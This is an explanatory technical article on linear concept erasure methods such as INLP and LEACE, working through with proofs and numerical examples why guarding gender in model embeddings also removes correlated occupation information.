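# Linear concept erasure and the loss of correlated attributes

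## Background: how an attribute is erased from a model's embeddings

Linear concept erasure is a family of methods for editing the vectors that a machine-learning model computes internally, so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen attribute from them. For example, a recruiting firm might have a classifier that predicts people's occupations from short biographies, and want it to ignore gender. If most of the nurses in the firm's data are women and most of the surgeons are men, evidence that a biography describes a nurse is also evidence that it describes a woman. Removing information about gender may therefore remove some of the information that identifies nurses. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) raise this concern about CV-screening software in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*.

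Withholding gender from the classifier does little good because other features of a text correlate with gender, as Elazar and Goldberg pointed out in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). Erasure instead edits the model's representation of the text. Throughout, X is that representation, Z is the attribute to erase (here gender), and W is a correlated attribute to keep (here occupation). Collateral removal is the loss of information about W caused by an edit meant to erase Z.

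### Embeddings, probes and projections

An embedding is the vector of numbers by which a model represents an input. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied a word embedding that assigns 300 numbers to each word. An algorithm had computed these numbers from Google News articles. Words with similar meanings lie close together, and the differences between vectors also carry meaning. For example, "man" minus "woman" is close to both "king" minus "queen" and "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". Later language models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, compute an embedding for a word in its context or for a whole passage.

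To find out what an embedding contains, researchers train a probe, which *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes as a classifier that predicts some property from a model's representations. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. If a linear probe predicts gender well, the embedding contains information about gender in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it.

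Several erasers need no probe, only means and covariances. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, and it is positive when they tend to rise together. Code a binary Z as 0 or 1, let p be the share of examples with Z = 1, and write μ₁ and μ₀ for the mean embeddings of the two classes. Then

Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

So the covariance between embedding and label is the difference between the two class means, scaled down by a constant. If half the biographies are women's, and women's biographies average 0.3 on some coordinate while men's average 0.1, the covariance on that coordinate is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

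Erasers delete a direction by projection. For a direction u of length one, the orthogonal projection subtracts from each embedding its component along u:

Px = x − (u·x)u.

With u = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the component u·x is 2, and subtracting 2u from x gives (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along u. A projection's kernel is the set of directions it deletes, and its range is the subspace its outputs lie in. Projections with the same kernel all move points only along the deleted directions, but they can have different ranges. An orthogonal projection moves a point to the subspace at right angles to the kernel, while an oblique projection moves it to a subspace tilted away from that right angle.

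An eraser works from a label on each example and has no access to the attribute itself. In their experiments on tweets, Elazar and Goldberg used race labels predicted automatically from each tweeter's location and choice of words, so the labels partly record dialect. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) erased gender from word embeddings using labels derived from the embeddings' own geometry. Along the line from "she" to "he", they labelled the 7,500 words furthest towards "she" as female and the 7,500 furthest towards "he" as male.

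### The families of erasers

The earliest of these methods computes a gender direction from hand-picked word pairs. Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as she–he and mother–father, and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, to get a single gender direction from these differences. They deleted this direction from words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and left it in words such as "queen". They also made the two words in pairs such as grandmother–grandfather equally distant from each neutral word. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, objected that this mostly hides the bias, because the distances between the neutralised words still reflect gender and can be used to recover it.

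Adversarial removal requires retraining the model. An encoder turns the text into an embedding, a task classifier predicts W from it, and an adversary predicts Z from the same embedding. Training adjusts the encoder to lower the task classifier's error and raise the adversary's. This is usually done with a gradient-reversal layer, which passes the embedding to the adversary unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient passed back to the encoder. After training, a new classifier can often still recover Z from the embeddings. The remaining methods edit the embeddings without changing the model's weights.

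Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) learns from data which directions to delete. It trains a linear probe for Z, deletes the direction the probe uses, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no probe predicts Z better than guessing the most common label. When Ravfogel and colleagues deleted ten hand-picked directions from word embeddings, a linear classifier still sorted words by gender with 80.7% accuracy. Deleting ten directions learned by INLP instead reduced the accuracy to 54.4%. For BERT embeddings of biographies, they trained 300 probes, and each probe for a binary attribute can remove one dimension from the embedding.

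Mean projection deletes a single direction, the line joining the two class means, so that the classes have the same mean afterwards. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, 2022) found that one such projection had the same effect on gender in word embeddings as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, 2022) proposed spectral attribute removal (SAL), which ranks directions by how strongly they co-vary with Z and deletes the top ones. For a binary Z there is only one direction of covariance, and by the formula above it is the line between the class means, so SAL and mean projection delete the same direction.

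Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) introduced R-LACE in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. The method trains a linear predictor of Z against a projection that may delete only a fixed number of directions. The algorithm alternates between changing the predictor's weights to reduce its error and changing the projection to increase that error. The set of allowed projections is not convex, which makes it hard to search, so the algorithm works in a larger, convex set that contains it. On BERT embeddings of biographies, deleting one direction reduced the accuracy of gender prediction from 99.3% to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% expected from always guessing the more common gender.

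LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) edits embeddings so that they are linearly guarded for Z, meaning that no linear predictor of Z beats a constant guess under any convex loss (a bowl-shaped measure of error). Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean embedding. They then derived the affine edit (a linear map plus a constant shift) that meets the condition with the smallest mean squared change to the embeddings. This edit is usually an oblique projection because it accounts for how the coordinates co-vary. It needs no probe, so it takes little enough compute to apply at every layer of a large language model.

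INLP and LEACE remain the standard linear methods. *MANCE* (2026), which proposes an add-on for existing erasers, lists both as linear, alongside newer methods that target nonlinear information. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) discusses LEACE together with SPLINCE, an extension by Holstege and colleagues that also keeps the embedding's covariance with W unchanged.

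### What erasure is for

Researchers most often erase an attribute for fairness. Ravfogel and colleagues were thinking of hiring and loan decisions, which should not depend on an applicant's race, gender or age. Another motive is privacy, and Shao and colleagues present SAL as a way to remove private information from representations. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) measures both the privacy gained and the utility kept. A linear eraser gives fairly weak privacy, since a nonlinear classifier may still retrieve the attribute.

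The third use is scientific, to test whether a model relies on a property. If it does, deleting the property should hurt its performance. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, ran this test on BERT with INLP. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, against 59% for guessing the more common answer, yet deleting that information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information (no、verb and so on) cut word prediction from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. If the edit also deletes something that merely correlates with part of speech, the experiment overstates how much the model relies on part of speech. To control for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the part-of-speech labels back to the model, retrained its output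 layer and checked whether performance recovered.

### The Bias in Bios dataset

Much of the evidence on gender and occupation comes from *Bias in Bios*, a collection of 397,340 English biographies that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) gathered from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept 28 occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). The job title supplies the occupation label, which the classifier has to predict from the biography without its first sentence. The gender label comes from the pronouns in the text and is binary, which De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge leaves some people out.

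They also tried the obvious remedy of deleting first names, the pronouns "he" and "she" and their other forms, and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms" from the text, then tested whether a classifier could still predict the subject's gender. Because occupation alone would often have revealed gender, they trained on a balanced sample of 1,000 biographies of women and 1,000 of men from each of 21 occupations. Occupation then gave no information about gender, and chance accuracy was 50%. A classifier using only the presence or absence of each word reached 65.5%, and a recurrent neural network reached 68.2%. Words such as "husband", "mother" and "women" were among the most predictive for the network.

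Those accuracies are modest, but they show that these texts carry information about gender beyond a handful of marker words and occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that men and women may describe themselves differently, or may have different specialisms within an occupation. If specialisms are the cause, part of the remaining gender signal is also information about a person's work, and an eraser has no obvious way to remove that part of the signal without losing the information about work.

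### Measuring what an eraser did

The true positive rate (TPR) for an occupation is the share of people in that occupation whom a classifier correctly identifies, and the TPR gap is the difference in that rate between women and men. Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test portion of Bias in Bios. One classifier, working from unscrubbed text, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. Women were therefore only 11.6% of the surgeons it correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would make the existing imbalance worse. To combine the gaps across occupations, researchers usually square them, average the squares and take the square root.

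To measure how well a probe can read an attribute from the embeddings, some studies report accuracy and others report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. It is the safer measure when one class is much larger than the other. For example, guessing "man" for every surgeon in that test set is right 85.4% of the time but has an AUROC of 0.5.

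Results also depend on who reads the edited embeddings. A frozen reader is a classifier left as it was before the erasure, and a refitted reader is one trained anew on the erased embeddings. Belrose and colleagues report both for LEACE on BERT embeddings of the biographies:

| Occupation classifier | Accuracy | TPR gap, all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After erasure, frozen | 77.3% | 0.084 |
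| After erasure, refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The last two rows use the same erased embeddings. Refitting the classifier recovered some accuracy but undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap, so most of that reduction depended on a classifier that had not adapted to the edit. Whether to test the original or the refitted classifier depends on the use. A firm can easily retrain a small occupation classifier, but Holstege and colleagues note that retraining the last layer of a language model is typically not feasible.

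Erasing one attribute can remove part of a correlated one. If a model encodes two attributes along directions whose cosine is ρ, deleting one direction by orthogonal projection leaves the other with a fraction 1 − ρ² of its squared length, as *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) sets out, so a cosine of 0.6 leaves 64%. A probe trained only on nurses may also still predict gender from embeddings guarded for gender over the whole dataset, a possibility that Ravfogel and colleagues raised when they introduced INLP. The owner of the biography classifier therefore needs to know what information about occupation erasure removes and what information about gender it leaves.

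## What linear guardedness guarantees

A linear predictor with weights a and constant b gives an embedding x the score b + a·x. A loss function turns the score and the true label into a penalty, and training adjusts the weights to minimize the average penalty. If all the weights are zero, the score is b for every embedding. Suppose 53.5% of biographies belong to the more common gender. Logistic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. Under this loss, the best constant predictor always gives the more common gender a probability of 0.535, and its average loss is 0.691.

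X linearly guards Z when no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant, for any convex loss. Besides equal class means, Belrose and colleagues proved two other conditions equivalent to this:

- Cov(X, Z) = 0, so no coordinate of the embedding co-varies with the label.
- Every linear score has the same average in every class of Z, a property they call statistical parity.

For a binary Z, equal means and zero covariance are equivalent, because Cov(X, Z) is the difference between the class means times p(1 − p). With more classes, Z is a vector with a 1 for the class and 0s elsewhere, and Cov(X, Z) is a matrix with one column per class. The column for class j is P(Z = j)(E[X | Z = j] − E[X]), which is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean. Parity follows from equal means because the average of a linear score over a class is the score of the class's mean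 embedding.

### From equal means to guardedness

The proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, the average loss over several predictions is at least as large as the loss at their average. For example, with squared error and two women for whom the right answer is 1, predictions of 0.2 and 0.8 give losses of 0.64 and 0.04, an average of 0.34. Predicting their average, 0.5, for both women gives a loss of 0.25 each.

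Now take any linear predictor of gender. Replace its predictions for the women by their average, and do the same for the men. By Jensen's inequality, neither replacement can raise the expected loss. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction for women is the prediction it would make at the women's mean embedding, and the same goes for men. If the two means coincide, everyone now gets the same prediction. The original predictor therefore did no better than some constant, and so no better than the best one. With η for the predictor and L for the loss,

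E[L(η(X), Z)] ≥ E[L(η(E[X | Z]), Z)] = E[L(η(E[X]), Z)].

The proof uses linearity only to equate the average prediction with the prediction at the average. For a nonlinear predictor, the two can differ. If half the women are at −1, the other half at 1 and all the men at 0, both groups have mean 0, but x² is 1 for every woman and 0 for every man.

The converse can be proved with logistic loss alone. At the best constant predictor, where the weights are zero, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights is −Cov(X, Z). If the covariance is not zero, a small step in the direction of the covariance lowers the loss, so the constant was not optimal. So if logistic regression cannot beat a constant on some set of embeddings, no linear predictor trained with another convex loss can either.

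### Accuracy and ranking

Accuracy is not a convex loss, and a linear rule can beat the majority guess on embeddings that satisfy the definition. Suppose the embedding is a single number, with four women at 1, 1, 1 and −3 and four men at −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both groups average 0, so X linearly guards Z. Yet the rule "positive means woman" classifies six of the eight people correctly. Logistic regression does not learn this rule, because the loss on the two confident mistakes outweighs the gain on the six correct answers. Using the number itself as the score gives an average loss of 0.997, compared with 0.693 for a constant score of 0.

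The same eight people show how weak this sense of statistical parity is. The average scores are equal, but three quarters of the women and one quarter of the men score above zero. Fairness research more often compares decisions. For example, *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) measures how far the distribution of predictions differs between two groups. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that equal means also don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5 for every linear score. In this example, the AUROC is 0.56.

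Haghighatkhah and colleagues call data linearly guarded if no linear classifier can do significantly better than always predicting the majority class. Mean projection can fail by that standard, since a few outliers can pull a class mean away from where most of the class lies. They also proposed projecting along the line between the classes' Tukey medians, which are centre points that have many members of the class on either side of any plane through them. This gives a weak guarantee about accuracy. With two classes of n points each in d dimensions, any linear classifier will make at least n/(d + 1) mistakes, which for two classes of 7,500 words in 300 dimensions means 25 mistakes in 15,000. No single projection can do much better in the worst case. Because Tukey medians are slow to compute in high dimensions, Haghighatkhah and colleagues recommend using the mean in practice.

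When guardedness is only approximate, a classifier can have nearly the same loss as random guessing and still be perfectly accurate. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell describe a classifier that always gives the correct label a probability just above one half. If that probability is 0.51, its average loss is 0.673, close to the 0.693 it would get by giving both labels equal probability, but its accuracy is 100%. Exact guardedness rules this out because it requires the classes to have the same mean, and classes that a plane separates perfectly have different means.

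Real embeddings seem to be less problematic than these constructions. After Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT embeddings of biographies, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance.

### What an eraser must delete

An affine eraser replaces x with Px + b, where P is a matrix and b a constant vector. Adding a constant does not affect a covariance, and the matrix can be taken outside it:

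Cov(PX + b, Z) = P Cov(X, Z).

The edited embedding therefore guards Z if and only if P sends every column of Cov(X, Z) to zero. *MidSteer* (2026), a framework for steering generative models, starts from the same zero-covariance condition.

With k classes, the columns of the cross-covariance matrix add up to zero, so they span at most k − 1 directions. Erasing a binary Z requires deleting one direction, the line between the class means. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT by deleting 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common tag.

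The condition does not restrict the range of P. A matrix of zeros satisfies it but makes every embedding identical. Choosing among the matrices that qualify requires a second criterion.

### LEACE as the smallest edit

For LEACE that criterion is the mean squared distance the embeddings move, E‖PX + b − X‖². An orthogonal projection does not always minimize this distance. It moves each point to the nearest point in the subspace orthogonal to the projection's kernel, which is why Shao and colleagues used one in SAL, but guardedness does not require the edited embeddings to lie in that subspace.

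*LEACE* illustrates the difference with a small example. Let x₁ and Z each be 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let x₂ = x₁ + Z. Only x₂ covaries with Z, so the direction to delete is vertical, (0, 1).

| Z | Original (x₁, x₂) | Orthogonal projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
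| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared change | | 2 | 1 |

Both edits move points only vertically, and after either one the two classes of Z are indistinguishable. The orthogonal projection sets x₂ to zero. LEACE sets x₂ to x₁, the best guess at x₂ that uses nothing correlated with Z. LEACE's projection is oblique because it moves points vertically onto the diagonal x₂ = x₁, not at right angles to it.

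In general, LEACE replaces each coordinate with its best linear reconstruction from those combinations of coordinates that do not co-vary with Z. It does this in three steps:

1. Whiten the embeddings. Subtract the mean and multiply by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of X. Every direction then has variance 1, and two directions at right angles are uncorrelated.
2. Project orthogonally, deleting the directions that co-vary with Z in the whitened coordinates. Because right angles now mean zero correlation, the nearest point is also the best reconstruction.
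3. Unwhiten. Multiply by Σ^(1/2) and add the mean back.

Written as a single formula, this is

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) Q Σ^(−1/2) (x − E[X]),

where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of Σ^(−1/2) Cov(X, Z). If some direction has no variance, so that Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.

For a binary Z the formula becomes easier to read. Write c for Cov(X, Z) and g for Σ⁻¹c, which is the weight vector of a linear probe for Z trained with squared error. Then

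r(x) = x − [g·(x − E[X]) / g·c] c.

LEACE moves each embedding along c, the line between the class means, in proportion to the probe's score for that embedding. In the example, g is (−1, 1), so the score is x₂ − x₁, which equals Z. Subtracting the score from x₂ leaves x₁.

Belrose and colleagues also proved that this edit is the smallest however the coordinates are weighted, because the best edit to each coordinate can be found separately. As a result, if a linear classifier was trained before the erasure and is not retrained, LEACE changes its scores the least in mean square of all the affine edits that guard Z.

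### Same kernel, different range

Mean projection also moves embeddings along c. For centred embeddings it subtracts (c·x / c·c)c, so it uses c to determine how far to move each point, whereas LEACE uses g. The two methods agree only when c and g point the same way, which happens when the line between the class means lies along a principal axis of the data. If SAL deletes every direction that has covariance with Z, it has the same kernel as LEACE and also guards Z. If the user deletes fewer of these directions, SAL no longer guarantees that Z is guarded.

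In one experiment on word embeddings, Shao and colleagues found that deleting the first direction did not affect a linear gender classifier, while deleting two reduced its accuracy to 50.2%. Deleting one should have been enough for a binary Z. A likely explanation is that the data were not centred. Their covariance formula assumes that the embeddings and labels average zero, and if they do not, the top direction can partly reflect the mean that both genders share.

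Whether a projection is orthogonal also depends on the coordinates. In the example above, rewrite each point as (x₁, x₂ − x₁), which loses no information. Mean projection now deletes the second coordinate, and converting back gives (x₁, x₁), the same edit that LEACE made in the original coordinates. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, prove more generally that an invertible change of coordinates preserves every linear prediction but can change what an ordinary orthogonal projection removes. They also prove that an edit that measures angles by the covariance of the data carries over unchanged. They add that covariance is still a choice of geometry, and that there is no special reason to think it reflects meaning.

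How much the range matters depends on whether the classifier is refitted after the edit. Holstege and colleagues proved that two projections with the same kernel lead to identical predictions once a linear classifier is refitted on the edited embeddings, if the loss has a unique minimum and training does not penalise large weights. This holds because an invertible linear map turns one set of edited embeddings into the other. In the example, both versions contain only x₁. The kernel alone therefore determines how much linearly readable information is lost. However, a frozen classifier that relied on x₂ would get a constant zero from the orthogonal projection and a usable substitute from LEACE.

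The gap can be large in a language model, because later layers use the output of earlier ones and are not retrained after the erasure. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, a 2023 Meta model, and measured how well it predicted text. Its loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Deleting the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. Using SAL alone would have made the model seem to rely on part of speech far more than the LEACE result suggests.

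Oblique projections have the drawback that they can lengthen vectors. In the example, LEACE moves (1, 0) to (1, 1), while an orthogonal projection never lengthens a centred vector. At some layers of some models, this growth compounded until the computation returned invalid numbers. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing the LEACE matrix with SAL's whenever the total variance would otherwise rise. The mixture still guards Z because any weighted average of two matrices that send Cov(X, Z) to zero also sends it to zero.

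### Limits built into the definition

Guardedness covers only linear predictors. It does not cover neural networks, or a classifier that takes another classifier's decisions as input, because the combination is not linear. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) sets the stricter requirement that the edited representation be statistically independent of the attribute. Belrose and colleagues also extend LEACE to attributes with continuous values, such as age, but for these the guarantee holds only for squared error.

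LEACE estimates the means and covariances from a sample, so its guarantee holds exactly only on that sample. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE will score at chance whatever the embeddings contain, so He and colleagues don't count that result as evidence about new data. On new data, a difference between the class means remains. Its squared size, in whitened coordinates, scales with d/n, the number of embedding dimensions divided by the number of examples used for fitting. For 768-dimensional embeddings, that ratio is 0.15 with 5,000 examples and 0.008 with 100,000. An eraser fitted on a small labelled set can therefore leave a difference that a probe detects on held-out data.

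The averages also cover the whole population, so female and male nurses can still have different mean embeddings if the differences within occupations cancel out across occupations. Bias in Bios bases its gender labels on pronouns, so LEACE equalises the mean embeddings of people with different pronouns, which may not cover everything a user means by gender.

Neither the definition nor the criterion that selects LEACE involves W. Holstege and colleagues describe LEACE as "oblivious of the main task", and their SPLINCE uses the freedom to choose the range to take W into account. Keeping the change small is not enough to preserve the difference between occupations. Suppose a frozen occupation classifier gives every nurse a score of 1 and every surgeon a score of −1. One edit raises half of each group by 1 and lowers the other half by 1, so the average gap between nurses and surgeons stays at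 2. Another edit lowers every nurse by 1 and raises every surgeon by 1, so the gap vanishes. Both edits have a mean squared change of 1, so a criterion based on distance rates them equally. The kernel does not depend on occupation either, so c is removed even if nurses and surgeons also differ along it.

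## Why deleting one attribute deletes part of another

Researchers can measure collateral removal by training one classifier to predict the correlated attribute W from the original embeddings and another to predict it from the edited ones, then comparing the results. The measured loss depends on the classifier. A frozen linear classifier can lose more accuracy than a refitted one, and a neural network may lose very little. Belrose and colleagues call the loss "collateral damage", and *MANCE* uses "surgicality" for an eraser's ability to avoid it. In most applications, nobody knows which other attributes an edit might harm. The example of nurses and surgeons is easier because their occupations are labelled.

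Any affine edit that guards gender must delete c = Cov(X, Z), the direction from men's mean embedding to women's. If most nurses are women and most surgeons are men, this direction also points partly from surgeons to nurses, because the women's mean includes more nurses and the men's includes more surgeons.

### Two parts of the covariance

To separate the two parts, take one coordinate of the embedding. A person's deviation from the overall mean is the sum of two deviations: the person's from the mean of their occupation, and that occupation's mean from the overall mean. Split the gender label in the same way, multiply the two sums and average over everyone. The mixed products average to zero, because deviations from an occupation's own mean cancel out within that occupation. Two terms remain:

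Cov(X, Z) = E[Cov(X, Z | W)] + Cov(E[X | W], E[Z | W]).

This identity is the law of total covariance. The first term compares women with men in the same occupation, averaged over occupations. The second term compares occupations with each other, and is large when occupations with more women have very different mean embeddings from those with fewer.

For two occupations, He and colleagues write the identity out in full. Let q be the share of people who are nurses. Among nurses, let f₁ be the share of women, ν₁ the mean embedding and c₁ the covariance of the embedding with gender, and let f₀, ν₀ and c₀ be the same quantities for surgeons. Then

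Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(f₁ − f₀)(ν₁ − ν₀).

The last term lies along the line between the occupations' mean embeddings, the direction a simple occupation classifier would use. Its length is proportional to f₁ − f₀, so it is zero if women are equally common in both occupations. If nurses and surgeons are equally numerous, and 90% of nurses and 10% of surgeons are women, the multiplier is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The covariance with gender then includes a fifth of the difference between the two mean embeddings.

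Separating the two parts would require occupation labels, and guardedness requires deleting the whole sum in any case.

### An example with two coordinates

Suppose W is 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, and Z is 1 for women and −1 for men. Half the people are nurses and half are women. W and Z are equal for 90% of people, so 90% of nurses are women and 90% of surgeons are men. The correlation between W and Z is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

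The embedding has two coordinates, x₁ = W + noise for occupation and x₂ = Z + noise for gender, where the noise terms are independent and normal with standard deviation 0.5. The coordinates are at right angles, and among people in the same occupation, x₁ contains no information about gender.

Since the noise is unrelated to either label, Cov(x₁, Z) = Cov(W, Z) = 0.8 and Cov(x₂, Z) = Var(Z) = 1. Within an occupation, x₁ does not co-vary with gender, while x₂ co-varies with it by the variance of Z that remains, 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Between occupations, the mean embedding is (W, 0.8W) and the mean of Z is 0.8W, which gives a covariance of (0.8, 0.64). So

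(0.8, 1) = (0, 0.36) + (0.8, 0.64).

Coding the labels as 0 and 1 would halve the covariance with Z but leave its direction the same. The direction to be deleted has almost as large a component along the occupation coordinate as along the gender coordinate.

A linear score a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ survives the deletion only if 0.8a₁ + a₂ = 0. Every surviving score is therefore a multiple of

s = x₁ − 0.8x₂.

The mean of s in each group is W − 0.8Z, and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √1.64 = 0.64. The last column below gives the share of each group that a classifier gets right if it calls everyone with a positive s a nurse.

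| Group | Share of people | Mean of x₁ | Mean of s | Classified correctly from s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 45% | 1 | 0.2 | 62.3% |
| Male nurses | 5% | 1 | 1.8 | 99.8% |
| Female surgeons | 5% | −1 | −1.8 | 99.8% |
| Male surgeons | 45% | −1 | −0.2 | 62.3% |

The edit meets the guarantee because women's average score is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−1.8) = 0, and men's is also 0. But it reduces accuracy on occupation. Before the edit, the sign of x₁ predicted occupation with 97.7% accuracy, and afterward accuracy is 66.0%. A neural network could not do better, because s is the only number left and "nurse" is always the more likely answer when s is positive.

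Erasure also reverses which gender the classifier favours. A linear classifier fitted by least squares to both original coordinates would reach 98.5% accuracy by using gender as extra evidence about occupation. It would recognise 99.4% of female nurses and 89.9% of male nurses, a TPR gap of 9.5 points in women's favour. After erasure, the gap is 37.5 points in men's favour, because subtracting 0.8x₂ makes women look less like nurses and men more like nurses, whatever their occupation. He et al. saw a similar reversal in chest X-rays. After LEACE, a linear classifier detected collapsed lungs less reliably in patients who had a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition.

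Gender can still be predicted within each occupation after the edit. Male nurses average 1.8 and female nurses 0.2, a difference of 2.5 standard deviations, which is enough to distinguish male from female nurses with an AUROC of 0.96. Before the edit, the AUROC using x₂ was 0.998, so the edit reduced this signal only slightly.

Deleting x₂ alone would remove all of the within-occupation signal and keep occupation accuracy at 97.7%. However, it would not guard gender, because women would still average 0.8 on x₁ and men −0.8. The sign of x₁ would match the gender label for 88.2% of people. Predicting gender from x₁ is imputation, which means guessing gender from occupation alone. Someone who knew the true occupation could do this with 90% accuracy.

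Whether that 88.2% is a failure depends on what the erasure is for. A firm that wants women and men to get the same average score cannot accept x₁, regardless of why it predicts gender. But when a hospital shares embeddings so that others can diagnose a disease, recipients will learn the diagnosis and whatever it implies about the patient. He and colleagues argue that in such cases, guarding the attribute over the whole population reduces accuracy to hide something recipients may infer anyway. Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes only the linear signal within each value of W.

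### Association, angle and noise

The example generalises to any embedding in which the two attributes simply add up. Suppose X = Wu + Zv + noise for some directions u and v, with both labels balanced, coded as ±1 and correlated by r. Then Cov(X, Z) = v + ru, and a surviving score with weights a must satisfy a·v = −r(a·u). Its mean in each group is therefore

(a·u)(W − rZ).

W − rZ is what remains of occupation after subtracting rZ, the best linear prediction of occupation based on gender. Its variance is 1 − r², or 0.36 in the example. This holds for any angle between u and v, though the angle affects how much noise comes with the signal.

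In *Hidden not Deleted*, by contrast, the loss depends on the cosine between the two attributes' directions. That rule applies when an eraser deletes v itself. In the example the cosine is zero, so deleting v would leave the other attribute intact, but guarding gender requires deleting v + ru. Erasing one attribute can therefore remove part of another even when their directions are orthogonal, because the two are correlated in the data.

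With the noise held at 0.5, the cost depends on the correlation as follows:

| Correlation of W and Z | Occupation accuracy after erasure | AUROC for gender within an occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 96.1% | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 86.0% | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 66.0% | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 58.1% | 0.97 |

When gender and occupation are weakly correlated, erasing gender lowers occupation accuracy only slightly, because the occupations still lie far apart compared with the noise. It takes a much weaker correlation to make gender predictable within an occupation than to lower accuracy noticeably. At a correlation of 0.2, erasure lowers accuracy by less than two points, yet gender can already be predicted well above chance among nurses.

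The accuracy lost to erasure depends on the noise as well as the correlation between the labels. With no noise, W − 0.8Z is positive for every nurse and negative for every surgeon, so erasure would not reduce accuracy. With a noise level of 0.1, accuracy after erasure would be 94.7%. A model that separates two occupations clearly can therefore lose most of the average difference between them and still classify nearly everyone correctly.

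### Why no guarded linear score can ignore gender

Better engineering cannot avoid the conflict. Let β be the share of women who are nurses minus the share of men who are nurses, 0.8 in the example. Proposition 1 of He and colleagues assumes that β is not zero and that the edited embedding linearly guards gender. No linear score of the embedding can then have both of these properties:

- Its average differs between nurses and surgeons.
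- Within each occupation, its average is the same for women and men.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a score has the second property, and let it average g₁ for nurses and g₀ for surgeons. If π₁ is the share of women who are nurses, women's average score is g₀ + π₁(g₁ − g₀). Men's is g₀ + π₀(g₁ − g₀), where π₀ is the share of men who are nurses. The difference between women and men is therefore

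(π₁ − π₀)(g₁ − g₀) = β(g₁ − g₀).

Guardedness requires this difference to be zero. Since β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so the average score is the same for each occupation.

The coordinate x₁ has both properties, so it cannot survive erasure. With g₁ = 1 and g₀ = −1, the average x₁ of women and men differs by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, only because more women than men are nurses. The surviving score s has the first property, since nurses average 0.36 and surgeons −0.36, but it lacks the second.

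A useful score therefore has to compensate for the difference in occupations between women and men. Let m₁ be the average score of female surgeons and d₁ the amount by which female nurses exceed them, with m₀ and d₀ for men. Setting women's and men's averages equal gives

m₁ − m₀ = π₀d₀ − π₁d₁.

If nurses and surgeons are equally far apart within each gender (d₁ = d₀ = d), every woman's expected score must be βd lower than that of a man in the same occupation. In the example this shift is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, the distance between female and male nurses in the table. Without a shift, π₁d₁ must equal π₀d₀, so the gap between nurses' and surgeons' scores would have to be nine times as large among men as among women.

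The covariance identity leads to the same conclusion. After erasure its two terms must sum to zero, so if the occupations still differ on average, there must be some covariance with gender within at least one occupation to cancel the term through occupation. For s, the within-occupation term is −0.8 × 0.36 = −0.288, and the term through occupation is 0.36 × 0.8 = 0.288. Within an occupation, s therefore co-varies negatively with gender, whereas x₁ did not co-vary with it.

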